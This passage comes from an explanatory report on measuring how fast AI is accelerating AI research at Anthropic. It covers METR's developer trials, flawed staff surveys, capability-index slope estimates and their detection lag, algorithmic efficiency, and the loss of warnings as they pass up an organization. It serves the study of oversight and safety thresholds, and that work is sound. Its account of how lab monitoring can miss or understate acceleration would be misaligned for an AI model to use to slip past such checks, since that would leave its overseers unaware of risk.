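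The developers could tell a long job from a short one, and their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without). But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to know because a developer who finishes a job with AI never sees how long it would have taken without. The screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some also reported that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

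Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the slowdown. It was partly due to the size of the projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, and to how well the developers knew them. The models are also long out of date, so the 19% is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on programmers in late 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between how much the developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect is more likely to have lasted, though the evidence is thin. Much of the case that researchers overrate AI's help comes from these 16 programmers. METR (2026), in a later survey of technical workers, knew of no other study that had collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

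### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and by February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). It estimated that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding these developers up and that both estimates understate the speedup.

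More developers refused to take part in METR's trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away.

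Suppose a developer has ten jobs to do. Eight take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. Over the whole list, AI cuts 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. But if she leaves the two long jobs out of the study because a coin flip might make her do them by hand, METR sees only the other eight and measures a saving of 10%. Leaving out the jobs where AI helps most makes it look less useful than it is. METR thinks that this affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but the people missing from the study are probably the heaviest AI users, who are also the most like researchers at a frontier lab.

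Two other problems would be worse inside a lab. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, couldn't say how long each task had taken them. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR has proposed ways around this, such as running shorter and better-paid experiments or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but more of them would refuse to join. All of these options get more expensive as agents improve, because each hour of AI work takes a researcher more hours to replace by hand. A lab that ran such a trial during a real acceleration would have to take agents away from some of its best people when the agents were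 most valuable, so sending out a questionnaire is much easier.

### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The most important question in Anthropic's staff survey was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. METR read the questions and reviewed the argument in detail.

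The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them considered the model likely to qualify, but a chief executive who heard "40%" would probably start preparing to stop. METR considers this a significant issue with the analysis, along with relying so heavily on people who are unlikely to be well calibrated about AI's effect on their work. In particular, it doubts that staff who have spent little time with a model, as is usual just after a new one arrives, can judge how much more it could do with better tools.

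Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and later reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, and METR, which saw summaries of the exchanges, found no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Correcting errors on only one side will push the result towards reassurance, even if everyone is honest.

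One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR said Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's wording was that 15 people had put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one hadn't answered. Anthropic was expected to correct the text.

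The survey was also not neutral. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stricter safeguards, and it opened by telling staff that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so an employee who did expect them had to contradict the form. METR treats this framing as a minor issue, like the follow-ups and the small number of respondents.

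The small sample may matter more for early warning, though. If one researcher in ten had worked out how to get the model to do an entry-level researcher's job, a random sample of 16 employees would miss all of them 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19). A random sample of 130 would almost never miss them all.

Even a perfect survey on this question could have missed a large speed-up, because research can speed up sharply before AI can replace anyone. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still choose the direction. Every researcher could truthfully answer that the model could not replace a colleague, even though the lab might be moving several times as fast as before.

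METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It had its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone.

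Anthropic's leaders can't count on having evidence from months of public use again, because the models most likely to speed up research are unreleased. The margin has also narrowed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

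### From 4x to 12x

Anthropic has also asked staff to put a number on their own productivity, and the numbers have climbed.

| When | Who answered | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier system card | Heavy users of the model it describes | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| March 2026 | 130 staff, about Mythos Preview | Median 4x |
| A few months before October 2026 | Staff using Mythos 5 | About 6x |
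| October 2026 | Staff using the strongest internal model | About 12x |

The March figure is the best documented. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat lower than 4x, and refers to METR's research on overestimation. The autumn figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. The Indian Express describes it as an average of around 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the same polls showed that staff could work up to 12 times faster. A leader who was told only "12x" couldn't tell whether staff meant an average gain in productivity or a maximum gain in speed.

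Taken literally, a 12x speedup would mean each of these researchers did a year's work every month. Meanwhile, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. Both could be honest estimates, because the first measures how fast researchers work and the second how fast models improve.

Take a researcher who spends a normal month on four weeks' worth of analysis. With AI she finishes the analysis in two weeks. There are no free chips for more experiments, so she spends the other two weeks building dashboards and small tools that would have taken her ten weeks by hand. Her team finds these about as useful as one extra week of analysis. The same month then yields at least three productivity gains:

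- On the work she would have done anyway, she went from four weeks to two, which is 2x.
- Everything she did this month would have taken 14 weeks by hand, which is 3.5x.
- The value she delivered would have taken five weeks by hand, which is 1.25x.

METR calls the first two answers speed and the last one value, and argues that value is much closer to a researcher's contribution to AI progress. It guesses that Anthropic's staff have been giving the 3.5x kind of answer, but nobody can check this because Anthropic has published so little about how it asked them. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, both kinds of question. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. So changing only the question can change the result by as much as the difference between two generations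 of models.

Greater value per researcher doesn't necessarily mean faster research, since the extra experiments may have to wait for chips. Respondents to the autumn polls were also describing the gain from the strongest model available to them, and some people at a company use it less or do work it can't help with. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as a faster company.

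METR's own survey gives some idea of how reliable answers above 10x are. Seven respondents answered at least 10x on two or more questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating. Two others described uses of AI that didn't seem to fit such large gains. One probably did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. These seven people were outside Anthropic and used weaker models than its staff had in October, so their answers don't show that 12x is wrong. They do suggest that people who give such answers are often thinking of how much they produced.

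### The case for asking anyway

Surveys are still useful. A lab can run one on the first day that staff have an unreleased model, long before anyone outside could study it. A survey can reach every team and pick up things that no log records, such as a feeling that the model's ideas for experiments have become worth trying. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that careful surveys of staff, managers and leadership are currently one of the best ways to assess how much AI accelerates the work, especially for models that the public can't use. The post therefore strongly criticizes how Anthropic handled its 4x figure. The number would be radical news if taken literally, but there was almost no public information on what it meant or how seriously anyone had collected it.

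It is also possible to distrust self-reports too much. Survey estimates of AI's effect on productivity tend to be higher than experimental ones, but some of the gap may be real progress. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

Kwa's post on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, which colleagues at METR dispute, is a partial check on the staff's figures. It uses several standard economic models of how coding and other research tasks combine. All of them imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That is a big assumption, but anyone who accepts Kwa's assumptions would find it hard to believe that the staff imagined most of their gain.

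The strongest argument for surveys is that they can show a rise even if the answers are always too high. If staff always overstate their speedup by half, they report a true 2x as 3x and a true 3x as 4.5x, so the reported speedup still grows by the correct factor of 1.5. That could be enough for a leader who wants to know whether research is accelerating.

Anthropic's series doesn't allow this comparison, because the models and the groups of people changed from one row to the next, and the questions may have changed too. Even with a fixed question, the error might grow. Suppose next year's model lets the researcher build twice as many dashboards and small tools in the same two weeks. Building them all by hand would have taken her 20 weeks, but the extra ones are less useful than the first batch, so together they are worth a week and a half of analysis. Her month's work would now have taken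 24 weeks by hand, so the speed answer rises from 3.5x to 6x, while the value answer rises from 1.25x to about 1.4x. An executive watching the speed answers would see a jump that looked alarming, and most of it would come from dashboards. So the question has to be about value, and its wording has to stay the same.

### METR's repairs

METR made several recommendations after its review of the 16-person survey, and METR added more after running its own.

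| Weakness | Recommended repair |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer is "<50%" | Add an option such as "<1%", or let people write any percentage |
| The form announces what it expects | Word the title and questions neutrally |
| Few respondents, with unknown experience of the model | Ask more people, and report what access they had and for how long |
| People answer about speed | Define the quantity carefully and ask about value |
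| People judge their own work | Also ask managers or researchers who study productivity |
| Each survey is a snapshot | Ask the same people again later |
| Long surveys tire people out | Ask fewer questions |

Most of these would take very little work. A lab could add a percentage box to its next survey this week, and one would have removed the worst ambiguity in the February survey. The question about value is harder to write. METR tried several versions, including how long it would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of yourself without AI your team would have to hire to replace you. Some were designed to get nearly the same answer but didn't, so a lab should probably ask two and compare the answers. Managers may have steadier views on value, since they already decide whether the tools are worth the money. Their answers would also pass through fewer people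 before reaching the lab's leaders, though managers can be as reluctant as anyone to pass on unwelcome news.

A more demanding idea from METR builds on its survey question about what respondents would give up to keep their AI tools. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for one month. METR considers this weak evidence because the choice was hypothetical and because the profit from the tools goes mostly to employers. It suggests asking employers instead, and actually taking the tools away for a month with some probability. A lab could ask a research manager how much computing or budget would make up for a team losing its agents, and sometimes hold the manager to the answer. A manager who claimed a 12x speedup in a Slack poll might then ask for much less than that speedup implies.

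Leaders should see the highest answers as well as the median. If a few researchers discover how to hand whole projects to a new model, their answers will be at the top of the range months before the median of 130 replies moves. Most of the highest answers will probably be exaggerated, as at least two of METR's seven were, but there will be only a handful, so someone can look at what those researchers have built.

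## Measuring the pace of progress itself

If agents make researchers more productive, and the extra work produces better models, the models' test scores should eventually rise faster. A lab can then measure how quickly its models improve without measuring how much work people and agents do. This is closer than code counts or surveys to what the thresholds are about, but it takes the longest to show a speedup.

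### From test scores to a speed-up

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because every model scores close to zero at first and close to 100% a few years later. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

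The method resembles the one that exam boards use when pupils sit different papers. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d*, each model has a capability *C*, and the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from a mix of external and internal benchmarks.

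An analyst measures a speed-up in the index by plotting each model's score against its date, fitting one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and dividing the second slope by the first. In one of Anthropic's calculations from April 2026, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break between the lines and 28.8 points a year after it, a speed-up of 1.9x.

This division makes sense only if a point stands for the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, and nobody can prove that it does. The main argument for this assumption is that Anthropic's models had climbed along a nearly straight line until the spring of 2026, so a bend probably means that something changed. But the tests can also bend the line. If a lab trains its models heavily on problems like those in the index, the scores will rise faster than the models' general usefulness. If the tests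 run out of hard problems, the line will flatten while progress continues. METR is already concerned about this. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The index lags behind research because a model must exist before it can be scored. A researcher who finds a better training method in March first tries it on small models. If it works, the lab uses it in the next large training run, which may take weeks or months. The lab then trains the model further on specific skills and runs the benchmarks. The new point might appear on the chart in the summer, reflecting research done in the spring.

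Changes in a lab's schedule can distort the slope too. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November 2026 to January. The delay will leave a gap on the chart that looks like slower progress, even if researchers keep finding improvements as quickly as before.

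Outsiders face a further problem because they usually see a model's release date, not the date it finished training. Suppose a lab used to release models one month after training them and now, after a year of growing caution, waits four months. Twelve months of progress would be spread over 15 months of releases, and a true speed-up of 2x would look like 1.6x.

### Where the line bends

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd reads Anthropic's index as showing about six months of ordinary progress in those two months. Anthropic fitted two lines to the index, one before and one after a break, and the estimated speed-up varied widely depending on which model it chose as the break.

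| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9x |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3x |

Both rows use the same models and scores, but with the break at Opus 4.6, the new slope depends almost entirely on one jump over two months. If Mythos Preview had scored 1.5 points too high by luck, the slope would be too steep by about 9 points a year, more than half of the old slope. With the break at Opus 4.5, the same error would change the slope less than half as much, because the line covers more than four months and includes a third model.

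An analyst who chooses the break after seeing the scores will also tend to find acceleration where there is none. Suppose a lab improves steadily by 1.3 points a month, but one month's model scores 1 point below the trend and the next month's scores 1.5 points above it. The index then climbs 3.8 points in a month, so a line starting at the low score rises almost three times as fast as the real trend. Most charts with some scatter contain a pair like this.

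At the time, Todd listed several possible explanations for the jump. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index. Anthropic might have used an unusually large training run, which would have brought gains early but couldn't be repeated at the same rate. Mythos cost customers about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times the size. The models might also have been acquiring general skills that make long tasks much easier, or the researchers might have become far more productive. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible and thought the productivity gain was too small to explain the jump.

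Anthropic was cautious too. It said that the gains it could identify came from human research, that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this, and that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue. Nine days after Mythos Preview, it announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. This did little to show whether the steeper trend would last, because Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and analysts also have to choose whether to count such models.

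A fairer test of a bend in a trend is whether the bent curve predicts models it wasn't fitted to. A curve that bends sharply to match one model's lucky result will usually miss the next model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of curve to past data on four measures of capability and compares how well each one predicts the points held back. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

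Epoch AI attributes that acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A good idea about how to train models can therefore change the slope, and an analyst who sees only the scores can't tell whether the idea came from people or agents.

By this standard, the cautious row of Anthropic's table did better. If the index had kept rising at 67.4 points a year, it would have gained about 34 points in the six months after April, compared with about 14 at 28.8 points a year. METR measured the slope again in the autumn and got a speed-up of 1.9x. A chief executive would have been wrong to panic at 4.3x, but would have had to wait seven months to be certain that the cautious row was about right.

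### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data. Its assessment, published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside measurement of a lab's pace so far. Its main finding is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote METR's plainer version of this finding, that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years from October 2023.

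The interval lies well above 1x, which makes it hard to argue that nothing changed. But it also includes 2x, so the scores can't show whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR's overall range of 1.3x to 3x is even wider.

METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. Almost every version still came out at around double, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, so it is unlikely that one odd model or test produced the result. The break in October 2025 also roughly coincides with Claude becoming able to write code on its own for hours at a time, which makes it less likely that the break comes from two models that happened to score well.

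#### Models that the public hasn't seen

Much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7x in the system card for a small model, Haiku 5.5. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9x.

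The extra points also changed the shape of the chart, because the unreleased models climbed faster than the old trend. Zvi thinks this means one can no longer argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. If that were so, the models after the step would have climbed along a line parallel to the old one. He points out that someone could still make that argument from the public models alone. People outside Anthropic would have had to wait for the unreleased models to come out before reaching the same view, and a lab that holds back its strongest models for safety reasons makes that wait longer.

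#### Ruling out computing power

METR is confident that computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, even though more of it makes better models and Anthropic uses more every year. If a lab triples its training compute every year, and each tripling adds the same number of points to the index, the index rises in a straight line. The slope would get steeper only if compute started to grow faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for many kinds of training and found that compute growth had not sped up.

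The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a different role for computing power. He notes that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that if the analyst allows for a jump, the line after it is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. The old slope was 15.5 points a year, so the index would gain about 29.5 points a year at 1.9 times that slope and about 21.7 at 1.4 times. A single jump of roughly eight points, or about half a year of progress at the old rate, would account for the difference.

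The objection is a good one for the published scores. METR has seen compute figures that almost nobody outside Anthropic has, which is a reason to trust its view, but readers can't check how it treated that one run. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Even on Ord's reading, there was a real acceleration of 1.4x.

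#### How much of it came from AI

METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considers the number very uncertain. If the causes simply add up, AI use contributes about 0.7x of the extra 0.9x, so without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times.

One reason to attribute a large share of the acceleration to AI is that METR doubts hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have kept it going for a year, though they may have started it. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their areas a great deal, and one said they had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which ones worked. METR heard that AI was still mostly assisting people, with some signs that agents would soon contribute more on their own.

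People may well have started the acceleration, with AI becoming its main source during 2026. Anthropic's account fits this better than its April statement about human research suggests. In August the company was fairly confident that factors other than its models had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed the models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

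Another way to check the 80% is to work forwards from productivity. Suppose that the speed-up equals the productivity gain raised to some power below one, because research also needs chips:

speed-up = (productivity gain)^*e*

In April, Anthropic estimated that staff would need a productivity gain of about 40x, ten times the 4x they were then reporting, before the overall pace would double. That makes *e* about 0.19. Todd reports a less pessimistic estimate from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, that the true gain was 1.6x and would speed up progress by about 1.2x, which makes *e* about 0.4. Applied to the 12x that staff reported in October, the first value gives a speed-up of 1.6x and the second gives 2.7x. METR's figure for AI's contribution, about 1.7x, lies between them. So the estimates don't contradict each other, but nobody knows *e* well enough to turn even an accurate survey answer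 into a speed-up.

#### Reasons to doubt the doubling, in both directions

The 1.9x estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that a computer or another model can grade, such as a coding problem with a right answer, and messier work may not have sped up as much. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If its normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15.5, the same recent scores would give a speed-up of 1.6x.

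One reason the baseline might mislead is that Anthropic may have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR says this could mean that Anthropic was closing a gap, which is easier than moving ahead, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Public data allows a partial check. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried one, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

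METR also lists reasons why the number might be too low, in a text that uncutnews reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and a single line fitted to the whole year understates the current pace because it averages those months with the slower ones at the start. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where models' test scores haven't sped up much even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

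METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and depends heavily on growing compute. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment now think the pace has roughly doubled, though there is still disagreement inside METR. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year and has since said that he was seriously wrong. These people had less reason than most to exaggerate, since the finding went against their own forecasts.

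### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has made a series of statements about its pace, and they are easier to follow in a table.

| Date in 2026 | Where | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| April | Figures published around the Mythos Preview launch | 1.9x or 4.3x, depending on the break; human research behind the gains |
| August | Risk Report, public version | Acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
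| August | Risk Report, private version | Central estimate just below 2x, with more than 2x "plausible" |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| 2 November | Share-offering document | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
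| 10 November | Share-offering document | Threshold met, on the basis of expected progress |

The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

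The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.3x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Rounding down is especially unhelpful near a threshold, because leaders need to know how close they are to it.

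The figures for the following months are also a poor guide to whether the pace rose or fell, because each measures something slightly different. August's figure was "less than 2", September's "at least 1.5x" is a lower limit, and the 1.7x in the Haiku card leaves out the strongest models. A leader who read them in order could be misled into thinking that progress had stayed comfortably below the threshold, or even slowed down.

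On the day of METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that he agreed with many of its conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

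Anthropic published its conclusion five days later in a document for investors. Zinner's (2026) *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article whose byline includes a bot, compares three versions of the document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. On 10 November, it kept that admission and announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo, describes the same change between the two November versions.

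The added sentence is perhaps the most useful evidence in the sequence. In it, a lab with its own capability index, staff assigned to measuring acceleration and access to every unreleased score told investors that it had already missed at least one acceleration while it was happening.

### Whether the threshold counts as crossed

Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold has counted as crossed since 10 November 2026, because an expected doubling is enough. The system card from the day before doesn't contradict this, because it covers one model, while the decision is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

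Whether the pace has already doubled is less clear. METR thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed that threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they hadn't. In a comment quoted by Zvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the November assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it. On Ord's reading of 1.4x, Anthropic would be well short. These disagreements are partly about dates, since Cotra's judgement covers three more months of progress than the one about July, and partly about whether to treat Mythos as a jump.

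Anthropic relies on expectations, so it doesn't have to settle these questions first. Its forecast has some support. METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident in that conclusion and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If the pace was about 1.9x in October and still rising, a forecast of 2x isn't bold. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Outsiders can dispute METR's estimate of the trend, but without those details they have very little basis for judging Anthropic's forecast.

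### How long a doubling takes to show

Even if everyone is completely honest and the lab has every internal score, it needs some months of new models before it can tell a real change of pace from luck. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many months.

Suppose that individual models scatter around the trend by *s* points, that the lab finishes a model every *D* months, and that its index used to rise by *b* points a month. On a known date the pace becomes *m* times as fast. After *T* months, the lab has about *T*/*D* new models and fits a line through them. The uncertainty in the slope of that line, its standard error, is *s* divided by the square root of the sum of the squared distances between the models' dates and their average date. For evenly spaced models that sum is about *T*³/(12*D*), so

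standard error = *s* × √(12*D* / *T*³)

The new slope is higher than the old one by *b*(*m* − 1). By a common rule of thumb, a difference counts as real when it is at least two standard errors. Setting *b*(*m* − 1) equal to two standard errors and solving for *T* gives

*T* = [12*D* × (2*s* / (*b*(*m* − 1)))²]^(1/3)

For example, if the scatter is 1.5 points, the lab has one new model a month, and the old slope is 1.29 points a month (Anthropic's 15.5 points a year), the lab needs about four months to detect a doubling. In that case 2*s*/(*b*(*m* − 1)) is 3/1.29, or about 2.33, and the cube root of 12 × 2.33² is about 4.

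| True speed-up | Months until the change stands out |
|---|---|
| 1.5x | 6.4 |
| 2x | 4.0 |
| 3x | 2.5 |
| 5x | 1.6 |

The last row is a little optimistic, because estimating a trend requires at least two models. The general pattern is still reassuring, because the most dangerous accelerations show up soonest.

The figures assume that the lab knows its old slope exactly and knows the date of the change. In reality it knows neither, so it would have to wait longer. Even under these assumptions, the lab has only an even chance of noticing a doubling after four months, because the true difference then equals two standard errors, which is the threshold for detection. To notice a doubling about five times in six, the lab would have to wait about 5.3 months, when the true difference reaches three standard errors.

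The wait also starts only when the first models from the faster period are finished. If an improvement in research takes three months to reach a completed model, the total delay grows from four months to seven.

Under the same assumptions, the formula gives about 42 months as the time a lab would need, releasing a model every month, to tell a speed of 1.97x from 2x, so the debate over those two figures could never have yielded much. By then the lab would have built its next several generations of models, and the pace would surely have changed again. A rule that depends on which side of 2x the true value lies will often have no answer in time to be useful, so the lab has good reason to act on an estimate of "about two".

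Halving the scatter in scores would cut the wait from four months to 2.5, while testing twice as many models would cut it only to 3.2. Some of the scatter comes from differences in the size of training runs, which a lab can correct for if it knows how much compute each model used. That correction would also answer Ord's objection. Testing the same model at several points in its training adds scores with little extra work, but those scores share whatever was lucky or unlucky about that model, so they count for less than scores from separate models.

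If the lab accepts weaker evidence, such as a change of one standard error, as enough to raise the question with its leaders, it can detect a doubling of the pace in about 2.5 months. When the pace hasn't changed, this threshold gives a false alarm in about one check out of six, and more often if analysts check every month and try several dates for the break. That is probably too often for a rule that stops research automatically, but it might be acceptable for one that only prompts a discussion.

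### Algorithmic efficiency

A lab that measures capability has to wait for finished models, and its results mix the effects of better research with those of more chips. It can instead measure the research by tracking algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing it needs to reach a given level of performance. If last year's method needed 900 chip-hours to train a small model to a certain score, and this year's needs 300, efficiency has tripled.

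The usual measure of pre-training performance is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how its pre-training perplexity had improved over time, called on other companies to do the same, and proposed this as a way to measure the industry's pace.

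Measuring algorithmic efficiency appeals to a lab's leaders because it could reveal a speedup quickly. In Anthropic's illustration, doubling the pace of progress takes a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency in a year instead of the usual threefold gain. Spread evenly over the year, that means each month's best method needs about 24% less computing than the previous month's, instead of the usual 9%. Researchers can measure this on small models in days, so they might see the change within a month or two, before any of it had reached a frontier model. The measure also excludes the growth in chips, which METR had to rule out separately.

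Measuring progress by the computing needed to reach a given perplexity has several weaknesses. A method that saves two-thirds of the computing on a small model may save much less on a large one, and the lab finds out only when it trains the large one. The savings from two methods may not multiply, because both might fix the same inefficiency. To keep perplexity comparable over time, the lab has to test every model on the same text and keep that text out of the training data, which gets harder as it collects more data. A given fall in perplexity also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in useful ability, so someone still has to translate it into the terms of a threshold.

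Perplexity also measures progress in only one stage of training. Much of a modern model's skill comes later, from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with the recent acceleration, rely heavily on it. A lab could double its pace through better reinforcement learning while its perplexity kept improving at the same rate. Anthropic gave METR historical data on algorithmic efficiency for both stages, which is closer to what a lab would need. To track its whole pace, a lab would have to measure how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of skill at real tasks, counting both stages of training, and replace those tasks as its models mastered them.

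## How the news travels up the organization

The analyst who sees a lab's capability index bend upwards usually can't order anyone to stop work. Her finding has to pass from researchers to managers, then to executives and sometimes to the board. Much of the evidence starts a step earlier, in the records of the agents that do the work, which makes four handovers. At each one, somebody decides what to pass on. Most of these decisions are sensible, but their effects multiply. If a true warning has an 80% chance of getting through each handover, one that starts with the agents has a 41% chance of reaching the board.

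### From agents to researchers

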